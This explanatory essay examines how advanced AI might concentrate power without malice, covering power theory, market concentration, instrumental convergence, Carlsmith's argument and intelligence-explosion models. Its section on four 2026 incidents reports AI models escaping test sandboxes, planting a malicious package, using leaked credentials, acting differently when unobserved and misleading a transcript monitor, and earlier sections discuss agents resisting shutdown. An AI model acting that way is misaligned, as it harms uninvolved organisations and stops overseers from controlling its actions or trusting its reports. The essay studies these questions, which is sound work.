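# How advanced AI could concentrate power without hostile intent

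## What it means for AI to concentrate power without malice

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people's choices shape important outcomes. The concentration is extreme when a handful of people decide nearly everything. Kings, monopolists and generals have all concentrated power, and there is a growing literature on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate it further than any of them did. Part of that literature covers whether this could happen even if AI systems follow their instructions and nobody wishes the public ill.

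In a hypothetical case, the owner of an AI company offers a small, indebted country a system to run its tax office, hospitals and planning department at cost. She means well, and the system does exactly what she asks. Hospital waiting lists shrink. Over fifteen years, the ministries let most of their staff go, her company comes to pay most of the country's taxes, and members of parliament stop debating budgets they can no longer check without the system's help. Then she decides to close a rural hospital. Voters object and parliament passes a motion, but the minister finds that no government employee still knows how to keep the hospital open. The owner reads every complaint but closes it anyway because she believes this will save lives, and she may be right. The country still holds elections, but voters can no longer use them to overrule her.

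### Power and its four kinds

The citizens of this country are healthier than they were, but they have lost power, in roughly the sociologist Max Weber's sense of the word. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. As long as the owner and the voters want the same things, there is no resistance, so an observer cannot easily tell which of them holds the power. The hospital is the first question on which they differ. Weber also distinguished power from authority, which exists only where people obey commands because they are commands. A bank that can push its rivals into a cartel has power over them but no authority, since it gives them no orders. The owner resembles the bank because she has never given a minister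 an order.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition of power to AI. They treat power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The actor may be a person, a company or a state, and it can have this power even if no one resists, for instance because people see no point in resisting.

People can become more prosperous while losing power. The historical sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. The twentieth century's advances in farming and industry greatly increased collective power and let the world's population grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. AI could increase collective power again while concentrating distributive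 power among fewer people. Evidence that AI makes people richer or healthier therefore doesn't show whether they still have a say.

Mann also sorts power by its source. Economic power comes from control over what people produce, trade and consume. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory by making rules and settling disputes. The fourth source, ideology, covers shared meanings and norms, but writers on AI tend to replace it with something closer to informational power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides this into epistemic power, over what people accept as fact, and narrative power, over how they interpret the facts.

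In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff sets out Mann's reasons for treating military power as separate from the state: the earliest states had little military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory, and soldiers sometimes overthrow the governments they serve. Domhoff adds that holders of one kind of power can turn it into another. An example from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, involves several such conversions. Three large AI corporations turn money into information by amassing a critical quantity of data, then sell the data to a government, which turns it into political control by using it to watch its citizens.

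### Concentrated at which level?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single country, company or even person ends up with almost all the power in the world. Power can concentrate at three corresponding levels (among countries, among organisations or within one organisation), and it can concentrate at one level while spreading out at another.

A little arithmetic makes this plain. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), for which they square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the squares:

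HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm scores 10,000 on the index. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, so a score of 2,500 corresponds to four firms.

Suppose that country A has 60% of the world's AI business, split evenly among three companies, and country B has 40%, split evenly among four. B's government fears falling behind and merges its four companies into one. The merged company catches up until each country has half the business. The index for countries falls slightly, from 5,200 to 5,000, but the index for companies more than doubles, from 1,600 to about 3,330, roughly as if a market of six equal firms had shrunk to three. Neither number measures what happens inside the merged company, where the chief executive might replace twenty thousand employees with AI systems that answer to her alone. Controlling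 a considerable number of people normally takes a staff, as Weber observed, and staff can object, leak or resign.

Real markets diverge in the same way. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites research finding that concentration in US product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. He finds that concentration also varies along the AI supply chain. Use of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, scores about 1,150 on the concentration index, the equivalent of nearly nine equal providers. But those models need compute, the computing capacity on which companies train and run AI, and compute needs advanced chips. The market for packaging such chips scores 8,100. One company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, so that market scores 10,000, the maximum. Somebody who looked only at chatbots would therefore think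 the industry fairly competitive. Akimitsu also repeats the standard warning that a high index may only mean that an efficient firm has won customers, so a market share is at best a clue to power in Weber's sense.

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme power concentration: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Requiring entrenchment is sensible because it keeps the term from covering every monopoly. The second condition fits poorly with gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence without anyone seizing power, because it presupposes somebody who does the disempowering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to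 explain how influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. In the invented country, they failed because the ministries had lost the people who knew how to run a hospital.

### Three meanings of "non-malicious"

People who say that AI could concentrate power without malice may have any of three claims in mind.

| What "non-malicious" means | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
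| The AI has no hostile goal | A general orders obedient military drones to surround parliament | The general may be as malicious as he likes |
| The people directing the AI mean well | A company withholds its strongest model for fear of misuse, and ends up choosing which banks and ministries may have it | They may still want control, and may be wrong about what is good for others |
| Nobody intends the outcome | Thousands of firms replace staff to keep up with competitors, until a strike no longer threatens anyone | Each firm may be greedy, though none aims at the result |

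The claims are independent. A group of idealists might seize a government to prevent a war, meaning well but fully intending to concentrate power. Firms that automate may care only about profit, yet not plan for workers to lose leverage. Mann calls this last sort of pressure diffuse power, because it constrains people without any command. His main example is the market, whose constraints people tend to experience as impersonal or even natural.

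Much technical work on AI safety deals only with the machine's goals. It aims for alignment, which means that an AI system reliably does what the people directing it intend. Those intentions need not be good, so the general's drones fully meet the definition. Other definitions are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI aligned with society as a whole might refuse the general's orders, while one aligned with its operator would follow them. When a company says its model is aligned, it is therefore natural to ask whose intentions, values or norms the company means.

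### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice, such as by faking videos to disrupt politics. An accident occurs when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives and pressures on everyone, including competent people with decent motives.

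The European railway system of 1914 is one example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer something like a test, which is whether changing one person's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. If it would, the cause lies with that person; otherwise it lies in the structure. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow off. A gentler owner in the invented country might have spared the hospital, but the state would still have been unable to overrule her on the next question. The danger from the general with the drones also goes beyond misuse.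 Replacing him with a loyal officer would keep parliament safe for now, but the drones would still obey whoever held the post after that.

As that example suggests, the categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The accident therefore had a structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says explicitly that the categories overlap and warns that a category of "structural risks" would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that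 "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That connotation is somewhat suspect, since somebody usually profits from a structure and could have helped to change it.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar division with newer names: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what the systems can do. When AI concentrates power without malice of its own, the risk is mostly systemic, except where a person gives obedient AI systems a malicious order.

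### How capable the AI has to be

Most arguments about extreme concentration of power concern systems more capable than those in ordinary use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks.

People now disagree about whether AGI already exists. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Siegler took the phrase for marketing. Within a week, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Australian specialists expressed doubts in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI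 era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the models of the day were not AGI. She quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This kind of standard is the right one for assessing the distribution of power, and matters more here than the label, because it bears on how much the owners of AI still need other people.

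### Today's baseline and three routes away from it

Power is already unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the three richest men's combined wealth at around $1 trillion, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than roughly a quarter of world output (by some counts the United States is slightly above a quarter), and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, which has the largest revenue of any firm, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6% of a world output of $110 trillion. Its like-for-like share would be smaller still, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while output counts only the value that each firm adds. These shares measure income, not military power or how many people inside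 a government or a firm take part in its decisions.

Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration of power. In a power grab, somebody uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, for instance through a military coup that needs no human soldiers. Economic forces could make a company or a country so rich that it easily sways existing institutions or bypasses them. Interference with public understanding would leave most people unable to see what is happening or to act together in their own interests.

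Hadshar's hypothetical scenario shows the routes combining. In 2029 a company named Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, pools the country's AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The council's systems all run on Apex's technology and quietly favour Apex, as does the advice citizens get from their personal AI assistants. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could take over the council outright, but they don't need to. This bias makes the scenario less innocent than the hospital example, but nobody seizes power by force.

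Specialists disagree about which route to concentrated power is most worrying. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some worry mainly about people who deliberately seize power, such as the head of an AI company or a head of state. Others worry more about economic forces that empower a few people who never sought it. The disagreement matters because the two risks need different safeguards. Requiring several officers to approve any order to a drone army would make a coup harder, but it would not help voters whose government no longer depends on their taxes.

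## Whether AI needs hostile goals to harm people

Long before anyone worried about the owners of obedient AI, people worried about AI that would obey nobody. Few of them expected such a system to hate human beings. They feared that it would harm people in the course of doing something else, and their argument has three premises:

1. A highly capable AI system pursues a goal that omits something people need.
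2. Pursuing the goal uses up resources, or removes options, on which people rely.
3. People cannot stop the system in time.

If all three are true, people lose something they need although nobody, human or machine, wished them harm. This is the argument from indifference.

### Paperclips and drives

The standard illustration of how AI could harm people without hostile goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal (something it values for its own sake) is to make the number of paperclips in the world as large as possible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions a catastrophe in which such a system converts all the matter in the solar system, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended the assumption behind the example, which he called the orthogonality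 thesis. It holds that almost any degree of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, nobody can count on a system to abandon a foolish goal as it becomes more intelligent.

To explain why the system would be hard to stop, the argument draws on what the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called "basic AI drives" in 2008. As Gallow summarises them in *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an intelligent agent to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would make no paperclips if somebody switched it off, and fewer if somebody reprogrammed it to dislike them. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The drive for resources supports the argument's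 second premise, and the drive to survive supports the third.

Each premise has a serious objection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it has enough patients for its trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this would be likely only if people had to program goals as bare instructions. He put the case to GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, and it refused to infect anyone and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad grants that no system will share human goals exactly. But an AI that cared slightly too much about green tea would also count as misaligned, and it would endanger no one. The premise therefore needs an argument that AI goals will leave out a large part of what humans care about. Thorstad's objection is a good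 one, but it relies on what a model says about a crime when asked, which may not match what a model does. One of the models in the 2026 incidents described below wrote that a certain act would not be acceptable on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation and eventually went ahead.

Whether a system has reason to hoard resources depends heavily on its goal. Gallow points out that if a system wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Survival is useful to the coffee-fetcher only until the coffee arrives, and the worry is about goals with a much broader scope. Even an agent with broad goals may stop short of destroying all its rivals.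 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't obliterate every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. This case is unusual, as Tarsney acknowledges, because agents who want different things and won't defer to each other are at least partly competing for power.

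On whether people could stop the system, Joe Carlsmith observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments assume the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI has to weigh the chance of failure against what it could get by cooperating. A system with many powerful rivals would be rash to fight them all over a goal such as making paperclips. Of the three objections, this one depends most on circumstances, since it weakens as soon as one system gets far enough ahead of everyone else.

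### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) proves a version of the claim that most goals call for the same means. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time, with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

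A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches outcome A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a hub, from which it can choose B, C or D and stay there forever. The agent is patient, so the brief delay at the hub hardly matters to it. Nobody knows what it values, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for it. Going right is therefore optimal three times in four, whenever the best outcome is B, C or D, even if the agent doesn't care about hubs or power.

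The theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't require the outcomes to be equally likely. Any four values, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on A in 6 of these and behind the hub in the other 18. "Most" reward functions, in the theorem, means that at least as many rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side. This holds only if the larger side contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and the agent has no other way of reaching either.

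They also give power a precise definition, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from a given state *s*:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and V\* is the most reward it can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of *s*, because the agent is already there and can't change it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

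Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, because a system that is off has no further options. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts can kill the player. For most ways of scoring the game, including ones quite unlike the real score, the best policy avoids dying at once because a living player can still reach many other states.

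### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom see everything relevant. Later theorems extend the result to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their goals, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. But in the original paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources to other agents' detriment, which is the step that would matter most to everyone else.

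A deeper problem is that the theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't choose them at random. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If he adds blackmailing and murdering her as options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to harm her than before. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

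The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad proposes replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the small case above, splitting A into nine outcomes would make going left optimal nine times in twelve. If a sensible agent would regard all nine as much the same, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent will do. But the argument that shutdown is unattractive relied on that number.

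Gallow raises a different problem: something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time. In the fork example, suppose that the values are again random numbers between 0 and 1, but the agent reaches the hub only two times in three, and failure is worth nothing to it. Going right is then the better choice only half the time (three quarters times two thirds), so the agent no longer tends to favor it.

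Gallow then investigates how an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would behave. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he does find that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many decisions, and, when it makes a series of choices, towards acts that allow more choices later. This last bias resembles the preference for the hub, but it isn't a preference for survival. An agent with this bias might play Russian roulette if each round it survived brought another decision. A bias towards an act also doesn't necessarily make that act likely. Somebody who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

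Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, defends part of the original idea. If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take it. In many real choices, however, each option allows something the other doesn't. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at a few excellent ones, so they may disagree about which option gives them more power. Tarsney proves that when we know so little about agents' goals, no complete ranking of options by power could predict their choices. Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since it could then get nearly anything it wanted. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power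 is more than enough to worry about.

The critics have the stronger argument about the theorem itself. The theorem gives a reason to expect agents to seek power if they have arbitrary goals and an easy route to power, but it doesn't show whether training produces such agents. Gallow concludes that the question calls for careful empirical work.

### Four break-ins in 2026

Some relevant evidence comes from unplanned incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment of why the models had behaved this way.

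All four happened during exercises in which a model had to hack into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in bounds.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to register there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Nobody had given Mythos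 5 the goal of acquiring money. It looked for money because the task seemed to require some, which is a very small example of Omohundro's drive for resources.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model decided it had reached a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when the target became inaccessible, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other people's systems.

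Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. This was a change from July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

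Several experiments cast doubt on that explanation. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly stated this only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. It always gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the live internet.

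Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anybody, but that doesn't show the model hid nothing. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for examining its internal workings also gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less confident than it sounded.

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had already shown that an AI system can do damage without a hostile goal. In the 2026 cases, the damage came from plans the models made themselves, which is closer to what the argument from indifference describes. The cases also give mixed evidence on whether people can stop such a system. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed Mythos 5 because it was misled by the model's reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged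 about 1% of the model's actions, but about half of them when researchers removed the reasoning. But PyPI took the package down within an hour, and Anthropic found that the filters in its released products, which were absent from these tests, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

It is much harder to say how often models would behave like this elsewhere. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and the two newer ones did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute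 deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

The models had orders to hack something and pursued that narrow task too far. This does not amount to an AI seeking power over humanity, and no person or machine gained lasting power as a result. The assessment is also Anthropic's account of its own products, although the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

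### Where Carlsmith's argument needs misaligned goals

Several more steps separate incidents like these from a loss of human control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets them out in six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it.

| Premise | Does it need misaligned goals? |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | No |
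| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | No |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | Yes: the power-seeking must come from problems with the systems' objectives |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | Yes, for the same reason |
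| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Yes: it is the same power-seeking on a larger scale |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | Not in itself, though Carlsmith has in mind disempowerment by systems that people have lost control over |

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

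No premise in Carlsmith's argument requires the AI to hate anyone. He does expect conflict, and contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The system would work against the people trying to contain it, but it could do so without malice, just as a bidder at an auction tries to beat the others without wishing them ill.

The argument does require the goals to be badly misaligned. Money would help Thorstad with many of his projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone defending Carlsmith's conclusion has to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power. If engineers can reliably prevent this, the argument fails at its third premise. But the argument covers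 only one route to disempowerment, and Carlsmith explicitly says there are other reasons to worry about AI.

### When the system obeys

Suppose that engineers solve alignment, so that every AI system reliably does what the people directing it intend. A million people could each direct one of these systems, or one person could direct a million of them. Power concentration depends on how many people direct AI systems and how much those systems can do. The definition of alignment specifies neither, so solving alignment can't settle how concentrated power will be.

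The argument from indifference also applies when the goal is a person's rather than the machine's. The owner who closed the rural hospital had a goal that left out something the voters needed, and they couldn't stop her. Alignment does ensure that the off switch works for whoever has the right to press it, but a perfectly obedient system will keep running when anyone else asks it to stop, if that is what its director wants.

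Harmless orders to AI systems can add up to a harmful result, even when control is spread among many people. If a thousand farmers draw water from the same underground source, and each has an obedient system produce the most profitable lawful harvest, the wells could run dry without any farmer intending it. People could lose political or economic influence in a similar way if each delegates decisions to AI to keep up with competitors.

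A system aligned with society as a whole might refuse to drain the wells, which would be a real safeguard. But someone would have to decide what society's interests were, train the system to respect them and rule on hard cases. If a single company did this for billions of people, it would hold considerable power over them, even if it did the job conscientiously.

Alignment may even make one kind of power concentration easier. A would-be dictator has good reason to hesitate before relying on an army of machines that might ignore his orders, and alignment removes that reason. Building unreliable machines is not a solution, because they could leave nobody in control. But if the machines are reliable, much depends on who directs the most capable ones, and therefore on how far one developer can get ahead of the others.

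## How a small lead in AI could grow into a large one

The leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their chatbots are fairly interchangeable (Cotra 2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*). Cotra worries about even a lead this small, which would concern nobody in most industries, because AI may come to do most of the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in what the systems can do than it does now.

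### AI that does AI research

The feedback loop behind this worry works as follows:

1. A developer trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work, such as writing code or looking for faster algorithms.
2. The developer runs thousands of copies of the model, which find better ways to train and run models.
3. With these methods, it builds a better model on the same chips.
4. Copies of the better model take over the research. They are more able than the old copies, or they need less compute, so that more of them fit on the chips. The next improvement arrives sooner.

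If the loop keeps speeding up progress without any more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. People also call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from better models to faster research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The paper therefore avoids the term and examines whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

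Human research can't speed up in this way, because people take decades to raise and train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total mental work grows more than 500 times as fast as people's. AI's faster growth makes little difference while AI does a small part of the research. Once AI's work rivals people's, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's pace.

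### The number that decides whether progress accelerates

Even if researchers kept getting better, progress could slow if the difficulty of finding good ideas rose quickly enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) represent the balance between these two effects with r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. Software quality is roughly how much useful work a given set of chips can do.

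In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Over some period, the laboratory doubles its total research to date.

- If r is 1, its software is now twice as good, so it does research twice as fast. But the next doubling of the total requires twice as much research, so it takes just as long as the last one. Progress is steady.
- If r is 2, its software has doubled twice and it does research four times as fast. The next doubling takes half as long, and progress accelerates.
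- If r is 0.5, its software is only about 1.4 times as good. The next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down, though it never stops.

In general, each doubling of the research total takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. (This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much in a month, which is generous, since they may duplicate each other's work.)

Nobody has measured r well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, chose a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates fall on both sides of it. The data are also poor, because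 researchers have to estimate both how much work went into the software and how much better it became. And the data describe human researchers whose supply of chips kept growing, unlike the situation in the imaginary laboratory.

### What three months are worth

Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, however long the race goes on.

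Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months but each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 2. The doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on. These times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, so in this model the leader completes infinitely many doublings before month 40.

| Month | Leader's capability, steady progress | Value of a three-month lead | Leader's capability, accelerating progress | Value of a three-month lead |
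|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.2 times | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 24 | 4 | 1.2 times | 6 | 1.4 times |
| 36 | 8 | 1.2 times | 88 | 3 times |
| 39 | 9.5 | 1.2 times | about 1,300 | 15 times |

For the first two years, the lead looks almost the same in both cases. At month 39, the leader is 15 times as capable as its rival, even though the rival has made no mistakes and is still only three months behind.

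The example depends heavily on r. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the one before, and progress would diverge only after about nine years. At month 36, the three-month lead would still give only about a 1.3-fold advantage, so a modest acceleration does little to widen a small lead.

The divergence would also stop at some point, because no algorithm can get unlimited work out of a fixed number of chips and some experiments take weeks however clever the experimenter is. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years. If both companies reach the same ceiling, the follower gets there three months after the leader and the gap closes again. A very large lead might therefore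 last only a few months, unless the leader used that time to gain a more durable advantage.

### What could slow the leader or help its rivals

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model implied that it can, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, implied that it can't. In that case, even a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers would spend much of its time waiting for chips. Since the same data supported both answers, a shortage of compute could slow AI research a great deal or hardly at all. If compute is the bottleneck, the company with the most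 of it has an advantage that rivals can't copy by reading its papers.

Ideas become harder to find, too. The parameter r already allows for this, but on the assumption that AI can do every kind of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an orchard robot that has so far picked the low-hanging fruit. Such a robot speeds up the harvest for a while, but then people have to pick the higher fruit. The range of research that AI can do is growing, however, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR's July note lists further reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, but its researchers didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and concluded that they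 "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

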